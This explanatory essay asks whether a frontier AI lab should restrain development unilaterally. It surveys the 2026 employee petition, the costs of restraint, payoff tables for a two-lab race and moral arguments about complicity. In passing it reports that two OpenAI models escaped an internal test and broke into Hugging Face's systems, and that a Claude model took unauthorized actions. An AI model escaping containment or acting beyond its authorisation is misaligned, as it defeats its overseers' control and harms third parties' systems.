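# Unilateral restraint in AI development: should a lab bear costs its rivals do not share?

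## The choice facing a lab that would hold back alone

Unilateral restraint in AI development means that one developer halts, slows or withholds risky work without any agreement that its rivals will do the same. The developers considered here are the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2026 leaders of several of these companies said that the field was moving too fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. Neither man proposed that his own company stop alone. Amodei committed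 Anthropic to only one unilateral step, admitting outside evaluators, and left limits on speed to coordination, which he said would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, promised that OpenAI would withhold further scaling unilaterally "as needed", but he also described automating AI research as the only way to remain at the frontier.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

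On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The signatories write that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any single developer or state from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Their only request is that the U.S. government support an international effort to develop those tools.

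Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon all signed the petition. Its website at one point listed 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

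The petition does not demand an immediate slowdown, although some coverage presented it that way. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, distinguished preparing the means to slow down from using them, and thought this distinction had made so many signatures possible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories' personal comments varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordination. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist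 of the lab Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

OpenAI and Anthropic were warmer towards the idea than they had been in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had then argued the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI held that democratic governments must set the rules, not private companies acting alone. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies gave statements of support after the petition, while Meta declined to comment. All this is good evidence of how people inside the labs see their position, but weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice. A company that would like its rivals bound by a common rule has a reason to say it has no choice, and OpenAI and Anthropic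 did hold back some work that summer.

### Kinds of restraint

A lab can hold back in different ways, and what it gives up depends on which it chooses. It may halt training, the computation that makes a model more capable. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a method that improves a model through feedback on its behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic also delayed part of its training. A lab may instead slow its training so that safety work can keep up, which the labs call pacing. OpenAI was doing this too, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued. In remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that pacing would be "well worth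 this cost".

A third option is to withhold a finished model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies have released some models first to selected partners. This limits misuse by the public, but the lab can still run the model internally and use it to build the next one. It also does not address accidents inside the lab. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. After the incident, the company went further than withholding it, deactivating the model and restricting researchers' access.

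Finally, a lab may refuse a particular use while developing at full speed. Anthropic refused to grant the U.S. government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that Anthropic is fighting in court. In its prospectus (the document that a firm files before it first sells stock to the public), Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A lab that refuses a use in this way loses customers and political goodwill but does not necessarily fall behind technically.

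A lab can also perform each of these acts under different terms with its rivals. The plainest form of unilateral restraint is to act with no agreement and no end date. In a limited pause, one lab halts alone but sets an end date, after which it resumes if its rivals have not followed. In a coordinated pause, several developers or states halt together under agreed terms. Marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 asked for something close to a coordinated pause. They wanted every lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admires the elegance of this demand. A chief executive who made that commitment would not have to pause as long as one major rival kept going.

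### What the first mover loses

The first-mover cost is what the first lab to hold back loses because its rivals have not. A safety test that every lab has to run also costs money, but it is not part of this cost because it does not change which labs are ahead.

A lab that holds back alone most directly loses some of its lead, the time a rival would need to match its current capability. A lab with a six-month lead that halts for three months keeps about half of it if its rivals progress at a steady rate. If AI is speeding up AI research, the lab may lose more. This is why labs attach such weight to automated research. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic presents this automation in its prospectus as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

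A lab's revenue depends partly on how its models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and then about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Mowshowitz nevertheless called the third quarter disappointing and linked it to a period when the company's models compared less well with its rivals', though he also mentioned seasonal effects and customers' objections to its data retention. If his reading is right, a few months of weaker standing had a real cost, but Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% over the quarter. A lab that halts training can also keep selling the models it already has.

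Investors and suppliers make a long halt harder than a short one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will owe about $3.1 billion a month under one arrangement for computing power once all the capacity is delivered. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could strain the company's liquidity, because customers pay according to use while many of these infrastructure costs are fixed. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The cash would cover payments under that one arrangement for about three and a half years, but only about a sixth of the total commitments. The company could therefore easily afford a pause of some weeks, but an indefinite one would call into question the growth it was counting on when it signed the contracts.

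Restraint could help or hurt a lab's staffing. It takes people off other work. Axios reported that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams while its product teams stopped developing new features. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may also leave a lab that has stopped building them. But labs also lose people by continuing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race to build uncontrollable systems. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for.

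The last component is influence over rules and over other labs' habits. Amodei argues that a company can do more to move other labs towards safer practice when it leads, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller Canadian lab Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plan a handful of the most powerful labs would agree on the standards and speed limits for everybody. A lab that dropped out of that handful might also have to follow limits set by others.

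These costs fall on the lab. When a customer moves from a halted lab to its rival, one company loses a sale and the other gains it, and the public may hardly notice. For everyone else, the important question is whether the dangerous work happens anyway. Replacement is the share of the forgone work that rivals do instead. Climate economists call the same effect leakage, when factories and their emissions move to a country with laxer rules. If replacement is low, the lab's losses make outsiders safer. If it is complete, those losses achieve nothing, and outsiders may be worse off than before if the rival is also less careful. Restraint can also delay things that outsiders want. Amodei has in mind cures for major diseases, and Pachocki regards the need to build defences against other people's AI as the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly.

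### A worked example with two labs

The following example uses invented numbers to combine the commercial losses from stopping with the risk of catastrophe. Two identical labs each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to continue or stop developing AI. If both continue, the probability of a catastrophe is 20%, which is within the range of 10% to 25% that Amodei has given for the chance that AI destroys humanity. The probability is 15% if only one continues and 5% if neither does, because existing systems still pose some danger. Each lab earns 15 if both continue and 10 if both stop. If only one continues, it earns 30 and the other earns 0. Let L be each lab's loss from a catastrophe, in the same units. A lab's expected payoff is then its earnings minus the probability of catastrophe times L.

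| What the lab and its rival do | Gain | Risk | Expected payoff | L = 100 | L = 250 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab goes on, rival stops | 30 | 15% | 30 − 0.15L | 15 | −7.5 | −30 |
| Both stop | 10 | 5% | 10 − 0.05L | 5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| Both go on | 15 | 20% | 15 − 0.20L | −5 | −35 | −65 |
| Lab stops, rival goes on | 0 | 15% | −0.15L | −15 | −37.5 | −60 |

With L at 100, a lab whose rival stops gets 15 by going on and 5 by stopping. If the rival goes on, the lab gets −5 by going on and −15 by stopping. Going on is better in both cases, so both labs go on and get −5 each, although each would have got 5 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop does not help unless someone can enforce it, because even a lab that is certain its rival will stop does better by going on.

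At L = 250, a lab does better to stop if its rival stops (−2.5 against −7.5) and to go on if its rival goes on (−35 against −37.5). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, both labs stopping and both going on, and each lab prefers the first. Each lab lacks assurance, meaning good reason to believe that its rival will hold back if it does. At L = 250, a lab gains 5 from matching a rival that stops and loses 2.5 from stopping while the rival goes on, so it should stop if it thinks the chance that the rival stops is above one in three. At L = 210, the threshold is a little over 80%.

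When L reaches 400, stopping is best whatever the rival does. The lab gets −10 rather than −30 if the rival also stops, and −60 rather than −65 if the rival continues. A lab that stops alone still does badly, but it would do worse by continuing because it would add to the danger.

Comparing the labs' payoffs gives the boundaries between these games. If the rival stops, stopping is better when 10 − 0.05L > 30 − 0.15L, which means 0.10L > 20, or L > 200. If the rival goes on, stopping is better when −0.15L > 15 − 0.20L, which means 0.05L > 15, or L > 300. Above 300, neither lab needs assurance that the other will stop. Between 200 and 300, the labs are in a stag hunt. Both labs prefer stopping together to going on together when 10 − 0.05L > 15 − 0.20L, or when L is above about 33, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma between about 33 and 200. Below 33, both labs prefer racing to stopping together,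 so they face no dilemma from their own point of view, a situation game theorists call deadlock.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated race in which each round, taken alone, is a Deadlock, with two unsafe players earning 2 each and two safe players only 1 each. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each in total, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. People who look only at the next product cycle can therefore disagree with people who look at the whole race about whether there is a problem to solve.

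### Which game the labs are in

Much of the argument over unilateral restraint is about which of these games describes the real situation. Journalists tend to choose the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", since any lab or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects that model for a race between states to build superintelligence. It argues that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, because the dangers are so great that each state would rather stop than win, provided that the other stops too. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the answer depends on how risky it is to let AI build its own successors. If the risks from two developers add up, a low risk makes going ahead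 beneficial, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a high risk makes going ahead harmful even to the developer that does it. If the risks do not add up at all, the same high risk produces a stag hunt.

The most fragile number in the worked example is the 15% risk when only one lab goes on, which assumes that one lab's restraint removes a quarter of the danger. If rivals replace nearly all the work that a lab gives up, and the figure is 19%, stopping alone is worthwhile only if L exceeds 1,500. At 20% it is never worthwhile, however large L is, because the lab gives up its earnings without reducing the danger. But stopping together becomes easier to sustain, because a lab whose rival has stopped now does better to stop too once L exceeds about 133, instead of 200. Someone who believes that rivals will replace everything therefore has a strong argument against stopping alone, but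 the same belief strengthens the case for a coordinated pause.

A fear of falling behind works in a similar way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing else matters". In the example, this fear acts as a further penalty on whoever stops alone. A penalty of 10 raises the upper threshold from 300 to 500 and leaves the lower one at 200, so the stag hunt applies over a wider range and assurance becomes more valuable. An extra prize for winning would instead raise the lower threshold. If going on alone earned 40 instead of 30, that threshold would rise from 200 to 300, and labs that might have trusted each other would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

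The size of L also depends on whose losses it counts. If it counts only the company's financial losses, L cannot exceed what the company owns. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which implies that much of the damage would fall on people with no stake in the company. The lab's executives may also count their own lives and their families' lives, and those who do may be in a stag hunt while their shareholders are in a prisoner's dilemma.

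Even with a correct L, a lab can work out only which choice serves its own interest. If L is again 100 and one of the two active labs stops, that lab loses 10, its rival gains 20, and everyone else's risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 15%. If the rest of the world would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, that reduction is worth 500 to them, and a lab that cares about them as much as itself ought to stop even though its own payoff falls. A lab that accepts duties to others may still decide to continue if it thinks it unfair to bear a loss for a danger that its rival is also creating. If the rival takes over all the work that the first lab gave up, the risk stays at 20%, the rest of the world gains nothing, and the lab that stopped loses 15.

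## The view that a lab should stop whatever its rivals do

Some people think a lab should stop even if its rivals take over all the work it gives up, because the lab itself would at least no longer be endangering the world. This view rests on a rule about what one may do to other people, so it does not depend on predicting how rivals will react.

The argument starts from the widely accepted claim that it is wrong to do something with a serious chance of killing many people who have not agreed to the risk. Defenders of the view add that building frontier AI currently poses such a risk. Much of their support comes from inside the labs. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that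 Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Another person's readiness to do wrong does not make the wrong permissible. A contract killer may not take a job because the client would otherwise hire someone else, or because he needs the fee. If building frontier AI is wrong in the same way, a lab has to stop even if its rivals continue and being the first to stop is expensive.

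The claim about danger is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs an AI company, says he is not worried, according to a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. The same post cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. A lab whose leaders agree with LeCun has no reason to accept the argument. If it persuades any labs to leave the field, they will be the ones that were already the most worried.

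### What Alexander calls SURA

Alexander gave the view its current name, SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), in a 2026 post arguing against it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his definition in a long reply. It groups three claims about actors who are "alignment-pilled", Alexander's word for those who take the alignment problem seriously:

- Companies are morally obliged to stop unilaterally, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
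- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress unilaterally, even if they expect others, such as China, to keep racing.

Alexander adds that SURA comes with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He opposes SURA, and few people may hold the whole view as he describes it. He saw a consensus for it among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that have long worried about AI. Mowshowitz replies that even a weak version is a minority position in these communities and that the full version is rare.

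A person can also accept one of these claims without the others. A company that stops withdraws a whole research programme, whereas an employee who quits leaves a vacancy that the company can fill. A government can halt every lab on its territory, leaving only foreign developers to take over the work, and it can put pressure on them too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, told Alexander that a state should obviously be willing to risk war over a foreign lab that is working towards superintelligence. This plan is dangerous, but it does address what happens if the race continues.

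Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. When Alexander compared working on frontier models to merely using them, Mowshowitz was appalled. He took the comparison for the old argument that doing evil is fine because someone else will do it otherwise, and wrote "I fully reject it". But he does not hold that a lab must stop whatever happens. He says he is not a deontologist, someone who thinks some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Racing to superintelligence seems to him "rather deontologically evil", yet he allows that "you might want to do it anyway" after weighing the benefits against the harms, as long as you do not pretend it is innocent.

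In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against Alexander's fallback plan, in which careful companies build up a lead over careless ones and use it for safety work. He applies a test he learned from Alexander's essays of the 2010s, that one should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In his view, the plan has people who believe they are the good side race to get a dangerous technology before the bad side does. Every competitor can believe it is the good side, and if all of them act on that belief, the result is the race they all fear. Buterin also borrows Alexander's distinction between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for either side, and asymmetric ones, such as logical argument, which work better for the side that is right. More computing power makes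 a careless lab's models stronger too, so he counts racing as symmetric. Buterin claims only medium confidence in these arguments.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, did what Alexander recommends employees do. He was a 27-year-old researcher specializing in pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. He left the industry altogether and, by Alexander's estimate, probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic stock.

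Coxon's posts also explained why people who fear the technology go on building it. He thought many staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought those at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that if they did not build it first, someone less careful would. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat. He thought anyone who tries to rush alignment needs extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

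Coxon acted unilaterally himself, but he proposed collective remedies and did not claim that each lab must halt alone. He was optimistic about coordination, thought that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more achievable, and suggested that the world might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

His departure raised awareness. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that people who quit major labs while raising the alarm have an effect. The attention supports his view, but Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, and reaching a large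 audience does not show that any lab has changed what it does.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The belief that Coxon attributed to his colleagues has a long history outside AI. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, published in Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main case is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover notes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber. He also thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

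It matters whether an act makes no difference or only a small one. Glover imagines a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. The principle also applies to risk. A lab that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people adds eight million expected deaths.

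When an act makes no difference, there is no harm to divide. Many people would then ask, as Buterin does, what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this test fails. If the description of the act includes everything that affects its results, the scientist has to ask what would happen if every qualified biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Again, nothing would change. If the description leaves those circumstances out, taking the job is wrong by this test, but following the test can also lead to disaster. For example, a state in a balance of terror might disarm because it would be good if all states did, and then be annihilated because no other state had disarmed.

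Buterin's test handles the first of these difficulties better than the second. If a lab excuses its racing by describing itself as the most careful competitor, the exception would in practice cover everyone, since its rivals would describe themselves the same way. That is a good reason for a lab to distrust its own view of how careful it is. It is a weaker reason to stop when the lab knows that others will not, because the labs that take Buterin's test seriously may then end up like the state that disarmed alone.

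Glover relies more on side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can look for useful research that his replacement might never have done. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he will have to deceive people for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some small effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. For example, a party that loses votes begins to look hopeless and so loses more. But Glover can construct a case in which these effects are not enough, where the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has almost no chance of other work. If the balance of side effects then favours taking the job, Glover accepts the excuse.

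Frontier labs are well known, so a halt by one of them would be more like a refusal by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which Glover remarks could have had a huge effect because of Russell's fame, than like the unknown scientist's. A leading lab's work also affects how fast its rivals move. One of the eight premises for an AI company's policy in Remmelt's *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?* (2026) is that careless rivals learn from the careful lab and catch up faster than they would have done alone. Rivals are therefore less likely to fully replace the work of a frontier lab that stops than a weapons laboratory with a queue of applicants is to replace a scientist who refuses to work there. But these are points about consequences, and a lab may also lose influence by stopping. Glover's paper can support stopping in many actual cases, but it doesn't support a duty to stop whatever rivals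 do.

### George the chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams criticises the view that people should do whatever produces the greatest total happiness. He describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a contemporary with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder. Williams looks for what might be wrong with taking the job even if it would produce more happiness than refusing.

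In Williams's other case, a traveller called Jim comes to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent Indians. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. For a utilitarian, it is obvious that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams objects that this leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

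Williams develops the objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility. He grants that the twenty deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but argues that "there is no acceptable sense in which his refusal makes Pedro shoot", because Pedro has intentions of his own. If the captain told Jim that his refusal left no alternative, the captain would be lying. Similarly, a lab that stops does not make its rival build anything, and a lab that says competition leaves it no choice is making a claim rather like the captain's.

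This applies readily to risk, since a person can be specially responsible for the dangers he creates as well as for the deaths he causes. It applies less well to companies, because Williams is concerned with people's integrity, meaning their hold on the commitments that make sense of their lives, and a company has no such life. Its founders and staff do, but their commitments may give them reason to stay. Someone who joined Anthropic so that careful people would be the ones building dangerous AI would abandon that project by resigning. Williams can explain why Coxon should not have to treat his objections as mere unpleasant feelings, but he gives no reason to think that Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed, has betrayed any commitment.

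### Wrongs that people do together

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) that an act that makes no difference may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made the victim worse off than he would have been anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong.

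The New Statesman describes Parfit's best-known example, the Harmless Torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the current on a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, but by the end all thousand are in agony. Parfit wrote that if the effects of each torturer's act cannot explain the wrong, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". Two labs that would each have built the same catastrophic system resemble the two shooters, and on this account neither could excuse itself by saying the other would have built it anyway.

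Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he described as very rough, he says that "the mistake was mine" and that there is never any need to appeal to what people do together. He defends the view that an act is right if its own consequences are best. The verdict on the two shooters is still hard to give up, so a defender of unilateral stopping can keep it, but can no longer rely on Parfit's authority for the explanation. The 1984 account is also incomplete, because it implies that the labs act wrongly as a group but does not specify how much one lab should sacrifice once it is clear that the others will carry on.

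In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint enterprise are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part changed anything. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crewman's contribution made much difference to the destruction. By the same reasoning, a researcher who knowingly does her part in an AI lab's shared project is accountable for it, even if a colleague would have run the same experiment.

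Rival labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are trying to beat each other, not carrying out a plan together. Kutz's argument therefore supports Alexander's claim about employees more than the one about companies. Even an accountable employee, though, might meet that responsibility by trying to change the project from inside.

### How much risk is too much

The captain's shooting of the villagers and the pain of the torturers' victims are certain, whereas an AI lab imposes a chance of harm. A ban on killing does not automatically imply a ban on risking death, which would forbid driving a car. Defenders of stopping have to say how large a risk is too large, and whether benefits to the people who bear the risk can make up for it.

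At Hubinger's figure this is not difficult. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing under its first traffic would not open it, even if another firm was about to open an equally bad bridge beside it. At one chance in a million, the expected loss is still 8,000 lives, but the risk begins to resemble those that societies accept from other industries in return for what they produce. The duty to stop therefore depends on a forecast of how dangerous the lab's own work is, not of what its rivals will do. Well-informed people differ enormously in their forecasts of that danger.

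### Clean hands at other people's expense

Glover considers Alexander Solzhenitsyn's statement, in his Nobel lecture, that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Applied to weapons research, this means refusing the job even if the refusal makes things worse. Glover objects that the person who refuses avoids doing wrong himself, but other people will probably suffer for it. He retells a story from Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away, when other sinners catch hold of her. She kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

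Williams had expected people to accuse Jim of self-indulgent squeamishness, and answered that the accusation adds no new argument. To accept it, Jim would have to treat his horror as an unpleasant experience to be weighed against nineteen lives, whereas he takes it as a sign that shooting an innocent man is wrong. Glover was only partly satisfied. Glover thought a man who said he could not bring himself to shoot would show an admirable trait that had too strong a hold on him. But a man who said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams, and would keep his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, would deserve the story of the onion. Glover judges a person separately from an act, so one can admire Coxon for giving up a fortune and still wonder whether every careful researcher should do the same.

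The objection is hardest to answer when stopping is certain to raise the total risk. Suppose that a careful lab and a careless one each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone if both go on, or roughly 20% in all. If the careful lab stops, the careless one can no longer draw on the careful lab's safety research, and its own chance rises to 25%. By stopping, the careful lab adds about five percentage points to everyone's risk of death, or about 400 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion. Nobody could complain that the careful lab had put them in more danger by going on, because each person is safer if it does.

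A defender can reply that real labs never have such certainty, and that each has a strong interest in believing it is the careful one. Remmelt's last premise, that everyone dies if anyone ever builds a sufficiently unsafe system, also makes the supposed benefit harder to obtain. A careful lab's safe system would then save people only if it prevented the careless lab from building an unsafe one, or if the careless lab adopted its methods. These are good reasons to doubt that many labs are in the position described, but they do not settle what a lab in that position should do.

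A better reply appeals to consent. In Williams's story, the condemned men and the other villagers beg Jim to accept the captain's offer. The people AI endangers have not asked any lab to race on their behalf, and Coxon's main complaint was that private companies were making this decision for them. But this would justify stopping only until the public had a say. If people understood the figures and asked the careful lab to continue, it could hardly claim to be respecting their wishes by stopping.

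Many philosophers who believe in duties of this kind think they give way when enough is at stake, a position known as threshold deontology. On this view, it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save two others, but perhaps not to save a million. Critics find any particular threshold arbitrary. For a lab, it also matters what the threshold measures. If it measures the net number of lives saved, 400 million must be above it, and the careful lab may go on. If it measures the ratio of harm prevented to harm done, the lab may have to stop. By continuing, the lab creates a 10% risk itself to lower its rival's from 25% to 10%. It prevents one and a half expected deaths for each one it risks causing, whereas Jim would prevent twenty deaths by causing one. If the duty gives way at ten to one, Jim may shoot, but the lab must still stop. Under either measure, the lab has to estimate how dangerous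 its rival would become, so its decision to stop now depends on what its rivals do.

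## The view that a careful lab should keep going

A lab may conclude that it should keep developing powerful AI because its rivals would be more dangerous without it. On this view, rivals will build powerful AI whatever the lab does, and having a careful lab among the leaders makes a catastrophe less likely because its own systems are safer and other labs copy its methods. If the lab stops, it loses that influence, and everyone still faces the risks from the systems its rivals build.

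Glover's weapons scientist said only that it made no difference whether he took the job. The careful lab makes a stronger claim, that the world is safer with it in the race than without it. If true, this is a better defence than the scientist's, but the lab has more to prove because it must show that its presence lowers the total risk.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on a version of this argument. Amodei recalls that some people used to think building AI carried fixed odds of disaster. He thought the odds depended on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that chose well, and got others to do the same, could make the world safer than it would have been without the company.

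Amodei calls this strategy a race to the top. Commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, in which companies neglect safety to keep up with one another, and he wants them to compete on safety instead. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and it also uses the competition for staff to spread responsible practices. When a recruit joins because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

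This account comes from the head of the company it flatters, and he does not estimate how much the practices reduced danger. The mechanism should also work best for practices that recruits notice and like. It has not worked for export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI was dropping its support for them while Anthropic kept its own. He also relays Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly choices, which includes delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and he agrees that the costs were substantial. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will accept costs for the sake of caution, but they don't show that rivals will follow, which the race to the top also requires.

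Amodei says his strategy is to show by example that responsible practices are possible, not to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He grants that this still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Anthropic has sometimes put more weight on being first. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of criticisms. If Amodei's milder view is right, a careful lab could slow down, slip to second or third place and keep part of its influence.

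A leading lab also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei concedes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR was still gathering evidence when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic withheld much of the detail. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drove the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. This secrecy may stop rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but they can still see its models and its revenue, and both give them a reason to hurry.

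Safety researchers also need capable models to study, which is another reason for careful people to stay near the frontier. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, which suggests a lab could now stop training for some time without running out of things to learn.

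### Alexander's Plan A and Plan C

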